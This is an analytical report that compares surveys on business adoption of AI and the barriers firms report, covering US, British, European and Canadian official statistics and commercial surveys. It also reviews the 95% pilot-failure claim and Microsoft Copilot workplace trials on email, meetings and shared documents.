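Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the surveys ask about AI. The Census Bureau asks a yes-or-no question about use in the past two weeks. The executives saw a list that included text generation, visual content creation, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and ticked whatever their firm was currently using. A finance director who does not think of the firm as an AI user may see visual content creation on the list and remember that marketing used an image generator for its last brochure.

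The Bureau's change of wording in November 2025 raised the national rate as well as the manufacturers'. The old question asked about using AI to produce goods or services, and Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment* that the national rate under it rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The new question asked about using AI in any business function, and the rate under it started at more than 17%. The Bureau never ran the two questions side by side, because a government shutdown had halted the survey for six weeks. But the rate had been growing by about a third of a percentage point a month in the year before the change, so two months of growth at that pace would have added less than one point, and nearly all of the jump must come from the wording.

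*The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, published by the expense-management software company Ramp, quotes the Bureau's explanation for changing its survey question on AI use. Some businesses thought the old question did not apply to them because they did not see themselves as producers of goods or services. Others answered no but revealed later in the interview that they were using AI for something else.

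A second change had no such effect. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new question also gives generative tools for marketing, product design and coding as examples. The national rate was 24.6% in the last survey before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The new name apparently confused few people, although the survey's normal variation could hide a small effect.

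The surveys also differ in who answers them. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are the best placed to know what their firms are doing, and their panels verify respondents' identities. But 72% of these executives use AI in a typical week, so some may be reporting their own use rather than their firm's. Allen suggests that leaders may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. The technology managers in DSIT's survey could under-report AI use by missing unsanctioned use.

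Yotzov and colleagues found that the American and British panels closely matched a decade of official figures on output and employment. This is good evidence that the panels reflect the business cycle, but they could still contain too many firms with an interest in AI. The Census and DSIT figures are a better guide to the share of ordinary firms in which AI has become a recognised part of the business. The 69% is closer to the share of firms, many of them large, in which a senior executive can name some use of AI.

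### How to read the barrier figures

The most quoted European result is that 70% of firms cite a lack of expertise as a reason for not using AI. The exact figure is 70.31%, but it covers only firms that had considered AI and were not using it. The AI Council at BCCI gives the size of that group as 11.1% of the firms surveyed. In a typical thousand EU firms, then:

- about 200 use AI
- about 111 have considered it but do not use it, of which 78 cite a lack of expertise, 60 unclear legal consequences, 59 data protection and 20 that AI is not useful to them
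- the remaining 689 or so have apparently never considered it, and did not get the question.

The 78 firms that cite a lack of expertise are 70% of those that considered AI, about 10% of all non-users and under 8% of all firms. DSIT asked every firm in its survey about barriers, and 60% named limited skills. British and European firms may differ somewhat, but most of the gap between 8% and 60% arises because the surveys asked different groups of firms about barriers.

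The same filter makes European firms look unusually convinced that AI is useful. Only 17.79% of those that had considered it said it was not useful to them, whereas 71% of British firms had found no use for it. A firm that sees no use for AI is unlikely ever to consider it, so the European figure would leave out most such firms. The AI Council at BCCI says the figures do not explain why other firms don't use AI, but still concludes that firms need training, internal rules and legal guidance more than demonstrations. That may be right for the 111 firms, but the 689 might well need a demonstration first.

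DSIT's report invites a different mistake. It describes ethical concerns as the most significant barrier, because 80% of the firms that cited them rated them somewhat or very significant. But only 22% of firms cited them. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all firms for which each barrier was both present and significant:

| Barrier | Firms citing it | Of those, share rating it significant | Share of all firms |
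|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools for developing AI models | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Projects too complex to integrate and scale | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| Cost too high | 23% | 76% | 17% |
| Data complexity | 21% | 70% | 15% |
| Dependence on one supplier | 7% | 60% | 4% |

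By this measure, ethical concerns rank sixth, and lack of a use for AI is a serious barrier for more than twice as many firms. The order at the top stays the same without the "somewhat significant" answers. About 31% of all firms called the lack of a use very significant, and about 10% said the same of ethical concerns. Ethical concerns can still be decisive for the firms that have them. One small construction business in the east of England could not see what AI would do for it "without losing one of us doing it".

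These figures depend on the options that respondents could choose from. Nearly half the firms named a lack of tools for developing AI models, although most users of text tools buy them ready-made. In the interviews, some firms that gave this answer did not know what products existed, which is closer to a lack of knowledge. Data integration is partly covered by two options, data complexity and the difficulty of integrating projects, so 21% may be too low a figure for it. The list did not include distrust of the tool's output or failure to coordinate between departments, so DSIT's percentages do not measure how common those two barriers are.

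### Is "no use found" a judgement or a lack of knowledge?

This is the most common answer in both the British and the American data, so the size of the whole readiness problem depends on how often firms are right to give it.

There is a good case for believing the reasons firms give for not using AI. A micro business in transport told DSIT's interviewers that it would still have to collect the goods, whatever happened to technology. Some firms with a lot of customer service valued the personal contact that AI might replace, and a small retailer thought people often underrated the social side of its work. Most of the firms without plans to adopt AI regarded it as inevitable in their industry, but some wanted other firms to adopt it first. One small builder in north-west England said it preferred "an established technology" to trailblazing.

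The results reported by users suggest that firms have lost little by waiting. In DSIT's survey 77% of adopters had seen no change in revenue, and most executives in the four-country survey saw no change in productivity. A manager who looked at those figures in early 2026 could reasonably have decided to wait another year. Some firms also said that their staff were too busy with daily work to look into AI, and for a business of six people the time needed to investigate may cost more than the subscription.

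Many of the firms that had found no use for AI also said they knew little about it. In DSIT's survey, 71% had found no use for AI and 60% had limited skills or knowledge. Because these add up to 131%, at least 31% of all firms, or about 44% of those that had found no use, must have given both answers. "Skills" could mean the ability to run a project rather than to recognise an opportunity, but some of these firms were probably poor judges of what AI could do for them. The American data support this, since not knowing what AI can do was the second most common reason for having no plans to use it.

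The uses that firms report are also rarely specific to an industry. Among British firms using or planning to use AI, 72% named administration and 72% named marketing. In the American data, writing and editing was the most common task for generative AI. Almost every firm has letters to write, including those in construction and haulage, so few can have no use for a language model. If the European figures hold more widely, most firms without AI have never considered it, so it is hard to describe their position as the result of an assessment.

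Few of the European firms that considered AI called it useless, but they probably considered it because they already suspected that it could help them. Firms that have not considered it might reach a different verdict, so this finding does not show that firms change their minds once they look into AI. The rise in American use during 2026 does not show this either. At the start of the year, 22% of firms expected to use AI within six months and another 22% were unsure, so use could reach 25% by November even if no firm that had ruled it out changed its mind.

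The answer combines the claim that AI could do nothing for the firm with the claim that it would not do enough to be worth the trouble. The first is probably wrong for any firm with an office. The second is often reasonable, especially in a small firm, but it depends on which use the firm has in mind. The construction firm's director might think of AI as a way to write letters, decide that the letters are fine already, and tell a survey that the firm has no use for it. That would be a sound judgement about letters, but the director would not have considered an assistant that explains why past projects went over budget. Survey results that record only the answer would not show which uses the director had considered.

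Researchers could separate the two readings by asking the firms that report no use whether anyone there has tried a tool on a real task, and which uses they considered before deciding. They could also show a random selection of these firms examples from similar businesses and see whether more of them then identified a use. Several of DSIT's interviewees without plans asked for such examples.

Until someone does this, the low ranking of data complexity should also be interpreted cautiously. A firm usually finds out that its job numbers do not match its site records when it tries to use them together, and a firm that has found no use for AI has had no reason to try.

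## How reported barriers differ by sector, firm size and stage of adoption

In DSIT's survey of British firms in early 2025, 21% of all firms called data complexity a barrier to adoption, and only slightly more AI users, 23%, said it hindered wider use. Among large users, the figure was 39%. If firms discover the state of their records only when they start using AI, users should report more data problems than other firms. But most small users draft letters or marketing copy with a ready-made tool that needs none of the company's records, so they may have had no more reason than non-users to look at them.

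### What changes once a firm has found a use

The lack of an identified use for AI varies with a firm's stage of adoption far more than the other reported barriers do. Of the firms with no plans for AI, 81% had not identified a use for it, whereas only 30% of users gave this as a limit on wider use. These figures come from different questions, one about starting to use AI and the other about expanding its use, but DSIT also asked users and planners what prevented adoption. The published totals imply that about 30% of them named the lack of a use. Across all firms, the figure was 71%. Firms with no plans were 80% of the total, so they account for about 65 of those 71 percentage points. The other 6 points must come from the 21% of firms that used AI or planned to, which means a little under 30% of that group named this barrier.

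The drop from 81% to 30% could occur because most firms overcome this barrier in time, or because firms that see a use for AI tend to adopt it while the others don't. The second explanation would produce the same gap even if no firm ever changed its mind. DSIT interviewed each firm only once, so its figures can't show which explanation is right.

Firms cite limited skills at every stage:

| Barrier | No plans | Planning to use AI | Using AI, about the past | Using AI, about wider use |
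|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited skills or knowledge | 59% | 68% | 60% | 54% |
| Lack of tools for developing AI models | 49% | 54% | 40% | 37% |

Firms that cite a lack of skills in surveys probably don't all lack the same skills. A building firm with no plans to use generative AI may not know what a language model can do, while one that already uses a chatbot may have nobody who can connect it to its accounting software.

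Firms planning to use AI were the most likely to see regulation as a barrier. Of these firms, 43% did so, compared with 28% of all firms, while 26% of firms already using AI said regulation limited wider use. Planners may have looked closely enough to come across the rules but not yet learned how little they restrict ordinary office uses. Alternatively, firms with a heavily regulated use in mind may remain planners for longer. Calling the survey's 219 planners again would help to show which explanation is right.

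Not all narrow use of AI results from a barrier. Among users, 21% said nothing technical was stopping them from adopting AI at scale, and half expected the same number of employees to be using it in one or two years.

### Large firms meet more barriers because they attempt more

Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. According to Destatis, 33% of German firms with 10 to 49 workers used it in 2026, compared with 49% of those with 50 to 249 and 73% of larger firms. But in DSIT's survey of British firms, large AI users reported more barriers to wider use than AI users overall. Cost limited wider use for 43% of large users and 25% of all users, regulation for 39% and 26%, and ethical concerns for 34% and 24%.

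Large firms have more money but are more likely to report cost as a barrier, probably because they are buying different things. They were much more likely than other firms to plan to build their own applications and models with bought-in tools (46% against 26%) or to commission or develop bespoke systems (39% against 22%). A six-person business using a free chatbot pays nothing for it and has no databases to connect. Among firms of all sizes that used AI or planned to and could say what they had spent on it in 2024, the median was £2,000, and 27% of users had spent nothing.

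If ambition explains the difference, it should be small among firms that have not started. Figures from Spain's statistics office, INE, allow a rough check. In 2025 about 11% of Spanish firms with 10 or more workers had considered AI but were not using it, and they gave these reasons:

| Reason for not using AI | 10–49 workers | 50–249 workers | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 83% | 76% | 74% |
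| Data protection and privacy | 54% | 50% | 58% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 54% | 50% | 49% |
| Cost | 49% | 48% | 42% |
| Availability or quality of data | 48% | 47% | 51% |
| Incompatible equipment or systems | 34% | 35% | 31% |
| Ethical considerations | 24% | 25% | 24% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 15% | 13% | 7% |

Large Spanish firms cited cost a little less often than small ones, and problems with data only slightly more often. Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* breaks down Eurostat's EU-wide figures by firm size, and they are similar. Among both medium-sized and large firms, about two cite problems with data for every three that cite a lack of expertise.

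This supports the explanation based on ambition, but 58% of large Spanish firms already used AI, so those that had considered it and held back are an unusual group to use for comparison. The firms with the most complicated data may also have started using AI anyway, because they had the most to gain.

Large firms that use AI are also more likely to train staff and hire people for it. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports on about 9,250 businesses that answered in April and early May 2026. Among businesses using AI, 68% of those with 100 or more employees had trained existing staff because of AI, compared with 24% of those with fewer than five employees. The shares that had hired people with AI skills were 33% and 8%.

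Yet 30% of the larger Canadian businesses named cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier, compared with 12% of the smallest. Part of this gap exists because 41% of the smallest businesses considered AI irrelevant to them and so presumably had no barriers to report. Excluding businesses that considered AI irrelevant from both groups raises the shares to about 38% and 20%, so the larger businesses still report this barrier nearly twice as often.

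In the British interviews, large businesses worried mainly about the security of their data, and small ones about accuracy. One very small retailer let AI answer customers and found that it "gets it wrong quite a lot of times", which led to problems with refunds. In a business that size, the owner has to deal with each mistake personally.

The official surveys are a better guide to how firm size affects use than Trinity College Dublin's *AI Economy in Ireland 2026* (2026), produced with Microsoft from a survey of 250 senior leaders. It puts active use at about 42% in small and medium-sized organisations and 44% in large ones, a smaller gap than some other surveys find. But it also gives 38.8% for the whole sample, which is lower than both, so these figures can't all describe the same organisations.

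### Sector affects how many firms use AI more than what stops them

AI use differs widely by sector. In DSIT's survey, 43% of information and communication firms used it, while 88% of builders and 88% of hotels and caterers neither used it nor planned to. In Canada, the rate in spring 2026 was 42% in information and cultural industries, 40% in finance and insurance, 9% in construction and 4.5% in farming, forestry and fishing. The Canadian question covers only AI used to produce goods or deliver services, so it probably misses some builders and farmers who use AI in the office, as the old American question did.

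The barriers differ less. DSIT asked British users what hindered wider use, and reports a sector's figure where it stood out from the average:

| What hinders wider use | All users | Sector that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Limited skills or knowledge | 54% | Farming, mining, manufacturing and energy: 69% |
| Lack of tools for developing AI models | 37% | Hotels and catering: 54% |
| No use identified | 30% | Arts and other services: 55% |
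| Projects too complex to integrate and scale | 26% | Finance and real estate: 36% |
| Unclear regulation | 26% | None reported |
| Cost too high | 25% | Farming, mining, manufacturing and energy: 37% |
| Ethical concerns | 24% | None reported |
| Data complexity | 23% | Retail and distribution: 33% |

Some of these differences make sense. The retailers that DSIT interviewed used AI to study customers and manage stock, which depends on good records. Banks have large, regulated systems, so new tools are harder to integrate. The hotels' answer is harder to explain, because 91% of those using or planning to use AI wanted it for creative work and content, and tasks such as writing a menu do not require developing a model. They may have meant that they knew of no product for other uses.

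The samples behind the table are small. DSIT interviewed 379 hotels and caterers, but only about 12% used AI or planned to, so the 54% probably comes from fewer than 50 firms. Sampling error alone could move that figure by 14 points or more in either direction. Construction's absence from the table is weak evidence about builders, because only about 40 of those interviewed used AI or planned to.

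Some of the differences between sectors may be due to chance. Nine sectors and nine barriers give 81 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about four would stand out even if the sectors didn't differ, two of them above the average. DSIT reports six, all above the average, so some of the differences are probably real, but the table doesn't show which.

Differences between sectors are also hard to separate from differences in firm size and the kind of AI. Among firms in farming, mining, manufacturing and energy, 51% faced significant barriers when implementing machine learning, compared with 28% of all firms using or planning to use it. For AI hardware, the figures were 53% and 31%. For text tools, 18% of all firms faced significant barriers, and DSIT singled out large businesses, at 27%, but no sector. Manufacturers' unusual difficulties therefore seem to be mostly with older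 or more physical kinds of AI, and size may matter more than sector for language models.

In Canada, information and cultural businesses used AI most and also reported the most barriers. They were the most likely to name privacy (31%), cost (24%), regulation (22%) and a lack of skilled workers (21%). Their rate of use was 2.2 times the national average, and their rate of concern about privacy was 2.3 times the average. Firms apparently run into many of these problems by using AI, since barriers that mainly kept firms from starting should be reported most in the sectors that use AI least. A low figure for a barrier in construction may therefore mean only that few builders have used AI enough to run into it.

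### Shared complaints and special ones

A lack of skills is the most widely reported barrier. It stopped more than 60% of the Italian firms that had looked into AI without adopting it, according to 9colonne's *Use of artificial intelligence in Italian businesses doubles in 2025*. In an OECD report of December 2025, cited in The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*, half of small and medium-sized firms named a shortage of skills and 40% named maintenance costs. A study of euro-area firms, described in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), found that skills also ranked first among non-users and light users, followed by privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems.

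Canada is an exception. Businesses there most often cited privacy (13%), followed by cost (11%). Survey wording may explain some of the difference. A "lack of skilled workers" suggests that a firm can't find people to hire, whereas DSIT's "limited AI skills, expertise or knowledge" also covers an owner who has never tried a chatbot.

Many of the firms that DSIT interviewed regarded regulation and data security as problems for their whole industry, but attributed limited skills to their own circumstances. This was especially true of family-run firms and those with older staff. The surveys suggest that many other firms had the same skills problem. Family-run firms may still have been partly right to see their ownership as a factor, since the euro-area study found that family-owned and single-owner firms were more often non-users or light users than listed firms or those backed by venture capital.

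Barriers specific to an industry mostly concern the harm that a mistake could do there:

- In construction, the architecture practice's question about liability for a faulty design has no equivalent in most office work. Builders also worried about physical safety around AI-operated machinery.
- In manufacturing, a maker of medical equipment had to be sure that products made with AI-operated software would be safe for patients.
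- In health care, the main worry is confidentiality. Privacy or cybersecurity was a barrier for 26% of Canadian health and social care businesses, twice the national rate, and regulation for 18%. The sector was not among the three heaviest users of AI, so greater experience with AI is unlikely to explain all of this.

A few sector-specific barriers concern the tools available or the firm's clients rather than harm. A small farming business used ChatGPT in the office but found the development of tools for its own industry "pretty poor". A mid-sized builder in London said its clients had bigger budgets and were pushing new technology, so the pace of adoption depended on them.

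These sector-specific barriers matter most when firms use AI for their core work. An architecture practice can use a chatbot to write its newsletter without settling questions of liability, but before using one to design a roof it needs to settle who is liable if the roof collapses. Most British users were applying AI to peripheral tasks in early 2025, which may be why the survey shows so little difference between sectors. Those differences could well grow as firms integrate AI into their workflows.

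Barriers that differ between sectors may still be reported under the same broad headings. "Confidentiality", for example, covers patient records in a clinic and tender prices in a construction firm, but the rules and the people who must agree are different in each.

### Why commercial surveys put data first

Surveys by research companies and consultancies often rank the barriers differently. In PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Readiness Gap* (2026), 63% of executives named data quality as a barrier and only 17% named a lack of trust in AI models. In the *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), by Deloitte China and the University of Hong Kong, data came third among the reasons why AI underperforms.

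| Survey | Who answered | Share citing data | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, February to May 2025 | All British firms with 5 or more employees | 21% | 8th of 9 |
| DSIT, same months | British firms using AI, about wider use | 23% | 8th of 9 |
| INE, 2025 | Spanish firms that had considered AI but did not use it | 48% | 5th of 8 |
| Deloitte China and HKU, published January 2026 | More than 100 executives, mostly at large firms in mainland China and Hong Kong | 31% | 3rd of the top 10 |
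| PYMNTS Intelligence, February 2026 | 65 technology executives at US firms with revenue of $1 billion or more | 63% | 1st |

Differences between the respondents explain part of the gap. The American executives all work for very large companies, most of which have moved well beyond chatbots in at least one department. Large British users also cited data complexity far more often than small ones, but 39% of them did so, so company size can't explain all of the American figure of 63%.

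Every barrier also looks more common when respondents name more of them. The American executives named four to five barriers each, while the British users named about 2.5 on average, based on the sum of the percentages for each barrier. Data quality was named by 63% of the American respondents and data complexity by 23% of the British ones, but the gap is much smaller as a share of all answers, at roughly 14% and 9%.

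PYMNTS also asked for the single biggest obstacle. Integration with existing systems and workflows came first at 19%, and data quality dropped to second at 14%. With 65 respondents, that is a difference of about three people, so the order could easily be due to chance.

The ranking also depends on which options a survey lists. Deloitte and HKU included "siloed departments preventing collaboration", which came top at 33%, two percentage points ahead of data, or about two executives in a sample of just over 100. DSIT's list had no such option, so we can't tell from these surveys whether coordination or data is the bigger barrier.

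The 17% figure for trust needs similar care because PYMNTS surveyed senior technology executives, many of whom presumably chose the tools. Of these executives, 71% blamed their own organisations more than the technology for limiting AI's performance, while only 11% blamed the technology. An estimator who has to put the tool's figure into a bid might answer differently, but the survey did not include estimators.

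Some of the companies behind these surveys also sell remedies for the barriers they report. *AI Didn't Invent Your Data Problem* (Brown, 2026) compares two reports that each gave a readiness figure of 7%. The consultancy Accenture surveyed executives at 2,000 companies, graded the companies' capabilities itself and rated 7% as ready. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services and the data company Cloudera surveyed 231 people involved in decisions about data for AI, and 7% called their organisation's data completely ready. Brown, a technology consultant, points out that the two figures measure different things and that Accenture and Cloudera both sell data work.

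"Completely ready" is a demanding standard. In Britain, only 13% of firms already using AI felt completely ready to use more of it, but another 41% felt fairly ready. PYMNTS' finding that 85% of executives had fragmented data also relies on a strict standard, because it includes 65% who described their data as moderately integrated.

A commercial interest can influence which options a survey includes and which result becomes the headline, though it doesn't make a finding false. Deloitte, which advises companies on reorganisation, concluded with HKU that adopting AI is "fundamentally a change management challenge", even though data trailed the top answer by two points. The commercial surveys are most useful as evidence about large companies that are trying to build AI into their operations, and the 63% figure should not be applied to a building firm with a hundred staff. Data probably is a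 serious barrier for the large companies, as the answers from large British users suggest.

### The claim that 95% of pilots bring no return

The best-known figure of this kind is that 95% of generative AI pilots bring no return. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Project NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) group that develops ways for AI agents to work together. The group reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

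The other 5% are organisations that had put a task-specific AI tool into use and credited it with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Most of the organisations outside the 5% had never piloted such a tool. About 60% of all the organisations had looked into one, 20% had piloted one and 5% had succeeded. The failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot was therefore 75%, which is still high but lower than the 95% in the headlines.

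In the same report, about 40% of organisations had deployed general-purpose chatbots. The researchers did not count these deployments towards the 5% because they judged that chatbots mainly help individuals and do little for profits. A firm whose staff all saved an hour a day with ChatGPT could therefore be among the 95%.

The definition also counts an unmeasured return as no return, and many firms don't try to measure one. In the survey by Deloitte China and HKU, 36% of the answers about actual returns were that a financial return was not relevant to the project, compared with 30% of the answers about expected returns. Only 9% of initiatives lost money, and 23% of the organisations had AI in operation with a measurable financial effect. These were large companies describing their own projects, so the 23% may be too high, but it is more than four times NANDA's figure.

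The sample also can't support a precise rate, because five percent of 52 organisations is two or three, and people who attend industry conferences are not typical of managers. The report also attributed failures largely to tools that do not learn from use or fit into workflows, and recommended agents that do, which is close to what the group works on.

The evidence still supports the narrower claim that, in the first half of 2025, few organisations could identify a financial gain from a generative AI tool built into a particular workflow, while general chatbots had spread much further. Similarly, only 12% of British users surveyed by DSIT in the same months reported that their revenue had risen since they adopted AI. The claim is also consistent with the idea that individual use needs little preparation, while workflow integration needs a great deal. The pilot failure figure doesn't distinguish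 failures caused by a firm's data, staff or departments from those caused by an inadequate tool.

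## What workplace experiments show about individual and shared work

If individual use needs little preparation and workflow integration needs a lot, then giving office workers an AI assistant without changing anything else should change the work they do alone but barely affect their shared work. Researchers could test this when Microsoft limited early sales of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into its office programs, including Outlook for email, Teams for meetings and Word for documents. Copilot can summarise a long email exchange, draft a reply or list what people agreed in a meeting.

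*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a generative AI tool at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences and agreed to assign at least 50 of them at random among staff it had chosen for the study. About half of the 7,137 workers got a licence, which they did not have to use, and the researchers followed workers with and without licences for up to 24 weeks.

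The researchers used Microsoft's usage logs, which record when somebody opens an email or joins a meeting but not what anyone wrote or said. The trial can therefore show how people spent their time, but not whether their work improved. Microsoft sells Copilot and employed three of the four researchers.

### Less email, the same meetings

| Weekly measure | Before the trial | Effect of offering a licence | Estimated effect on regular users |
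|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Time on email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Working time in blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
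| Documents finished as main editor | 0.8 | No clear change | No clear change |

Regular users, meaning those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, spent 31% less time on email. They answered about as many conversations, so they were apparently not just ignoring messages.

A Copilot licence added an estimated five minutes of meetings a week. The estimate is fairly precise, with a margin of error from a decrease of about half a minute to an increase of ten minutes. Yet workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program.

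Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations for why total meeting time stayed the same. Copilot might have made meetings more productive, so that teams found more to do in them. Or people may have changed only what they could change alone. A worker can reorganise her inbox without asking anybody, but she needs the agreement of everyone who attends to shorten the weekly project meeting. They favour this coordination explanation because time in recurring meetings did not change either. Workers with a licence did become slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which requires nobody's consent.

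The results for documents fit this explanation less well. Regular users finished documents that they edited with colleagues about three days (25%) sooner, but finished documents that they wrote alone no sooner than before. If people changed whatever they controlled themselves, single-author documents should have improved first. Dillon and colleagues suggest that shared documents leave more time to save because they take longer (12 days on average), and that workers may be happier to let AI track their colleagues' edits than to let it write for them. The main editor can also deal with those edits faster without anyone else changing how they work. The estimate for single-author documents is also imprecise, and the data are consistent with a saving of up to about 9% from the offer of a licence.

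### How much time the workers saved

The figures of 1.3 and 3.6 hours come from the same data. The first is the average difference between everyone who was offered a licence, including people who ignored the tool, and everyone who was not. Economists call this the intent-to-treat estimate. The second estimates the difference for workers who became regular users because of the offer.

The offer of a licence made roughly 36% of workers regular users (1.3 divided by 3.6). Every 100 workers with a licence together saved about 129 hours a week, and if the 36 who became regular users because of it accounted for the whole saving, each saved 3.6 hours.

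However, most of the other 64 used Copilot occasionally. If those 64 saved half an hour each, that would be 32 of the 129 hours, leaving 97 for the regular users, or 2.7 each. The 3.6-hour estimate for regular users is therefore probably too high, because it counts everyone's savings as theirs.

In the abstract of a revised version, Dillon and colleagues report that users, defined as the 80% of licensed workers who used the tool, spent two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the trial. This implies a saving of about 1.6 hours for each worker offered a licence. The estimate for users fell from 3.6 hours to two mostly because the definition of a user was broadened, not because the benefit shrank. A firm deciding whether to buy licences for a whole department should expect a saving closer to the average across everyone offered one, since it will also pay for people who rarely open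 the tool.

Even 1.3 hours may overstate the working time saved. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 56 firms and just over 6,000 workers from the same experiment, so its results are not independent confirmation. It measured only the time people spent reading email, 2.8 hours a week, and found that workers with a licence spent 12 minutes less.

The other analysis has a much higher total because it counts email in sessions, which continue until a worker has gone 15 minutes without opening a message. Someone who reads one message at 10:00 and another at 10:14, for a minute each, has a 15-minute session, even if she worked on a budget in between. If Copilot's summary lets her skip the later message, the session shrinks by 14 minutes, although she has saved only one minute of reading. Sessions do include time spent writing replies, which the narrower measure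 misses, and fewer interruptions have some value too. But the 1.3 hours is not a measure of time that the firm can reassign to other work.

### The firm mattered more than the industry

The share of licensed workers using Copilot peaked at 55% in the first weeks and settled at around 37% in the last two months. The average worker used it in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% of weeks at the firm with the highest. All of the firms had volunteered to be early customers.

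Dillon and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in workers' use they could account for with different facts about each worker:

| What the researchers took into account | Variation in use explained |
|---|---|
| Industry | 4.5% |
| Work habits before the trial, such as hours in meetings | 11.8% |
| Firm | 25.6% |
| Firm, work habits and share of close colleagues with a licence | 29.5% |

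The 25.6% explained by firm includes the 4.5% explained by industry, because each firm belongs to one industry. About 21 percentage points therefore reflect differences between firms in the same industry. Training and management could explain these differences, but the researchers had no data on either. Firms also differed in when they joined and in whether they recruited from one department or many. Industry and starting month together explained 11.5%, compared with 4.5% for industry alone, so part of the apparent difference between firms is due to timing.

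Sector barriers may matter more than the trial suggests, because it excluded the firms and workers for whom sector probably matters most. It included only large firms that had already bought the tool, which ruled out any builder that had found no use for AI. Within those firms, it included only people who spent much of their day in Microsoft's office programs, which ruled out bricklayers and machine operators. Even so, construction and manufacturing firms had the lowest average use, at 27% of weeks, compared with 48% in telecommunications. The figures do suggest that, among office workers in large and willing firms, knowing the industry is of little help in predicting who will use an assistant.

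The companion report by Dillon and colleagues also compares what the licences achieved in different industries:

| Industry group | Change in time reading email, per week | Change in time to finish a Word document |
|---|---|---|
| Retail and consumer goods | −14 minutes | −1.1 days |
| Construction, manufacturing, energy and mining | −14 minutes | No clear change |
| Telecommunications and technology | −14 minutes | −1.5 days |

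The saving on email was about the same in all three groups. The gap in documents is harder to interpret, because the researchers tested 18 measures in each group and some differences would appear by chance. A contract or safety document may also have to wait for approval, however quickly its author drafts it.

### Why meetings may have stayed the same

Dillon and colleagues found few substantive differences between workers with more licensed colleagues and workers with fewer. They split the workers at the median, which was only one close colleague with a licence, or about 12% of the people a worker worked with most. Offering a licence cut time on email by 1.4 hours in the group with more licensed colleagues and by 1.2 hours in the other, and meeting time did not clearly change in either. Coordination would be a stronger explanation for the unchanged meetings if the group with more licensed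 colleagues had changed its meetings more. Work on shared documents sped up more in that group, but the difference could be due to chance.

They suggest that larger changes depend on the whole firm's strategy, and that giving a few colleagues the same tool is not enough. This is plausible, since almost no company in 2023 had a plan for reorganising work around generative AI. The trial tested the assistant without the complementary investments it needs according to theory. But the result has other possible explanations.

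Even the group with more Copilot licences had too few. On average, 37% of these workers' close colleagues had one, and many workers had just one such colleague. Three Copilot users in a weekly meeting of eight people are hardly in a position to redesign it. Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been unable to detect an effect for this reason. The number of colleagues with a licence was also not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of department they came from.

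The average change in meeting time was nearly zero, but meeting time may also have changed in opposite directions at different firms. In the companion report, it rose significantly at six firms and fell significantly at six others. With 56 firms, about three would show a significant change by chance, so some of these changes are probably real. Workers with a licence spent 27 minutes more a week in meetings at the firms with increases and 25 minutes less at the firms with decreases. These amounts are probably exaggerated, because the researchers picked out the firms with the clearest changes. At one customer, coordination increased the time spent in meetings. Staff used to take turns writing a document, but now they meet to discuss the subject, and Copilot drafts the document from the transcript.

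It is also possible that summaries do not shorten meetings. They save people from taking notes and help those who were absent, but logs of meeting time do not capture either benefit.

These explanations would lead a firm to different decisions. If too few colleagues had the tool, the firm could buy more licences. If people could not agree on a new routine, someone with authority over several teams would have to set one. If summaries do not shorten meetings, neither step would help, and the firm should look for the benefit elsewhere. The trial cannot show which explanation is correct, because no team received both a full set of licences and a new way of working.

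### A prescribed way of working together

Microsoft researchers later tested a routine much like that customer's. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 194 pairs of employees at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. into two groups. Everyone had Copilot and 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs could work as they liked. The others had to meet on Teams, talk the plan through and then ask Copilot to write the first draft from the transcript.

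Pairs given the prescribed routine did worse than pairs working freely. Each group had 97 pairs, and 71 of those given the routine produced a document, compared with 93 of those working freely. Documents from the pairs given the routine scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, compared with 15.6 for the pairs working freely.

Many pairs did not follow the routine. Among the 62 for which the researchers had both a document and information about how the pair had worked, 23 could not meet online and 17 met but used Copilot separately. The 22 pairs that followed the routine scored 12.5, well below the 17.2 scored by free-working pairs for which the researchers had comparable information. Those 22 may differ from the rest in other ways, but their low score suggests that failed calls were not the only problem. Farach and colleagues point out that agreeing, talking and waiting for each other took time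 that the free-working pairs could spend on the plan, and that Copilot had no information about the business beyond what the pair had said aloud.

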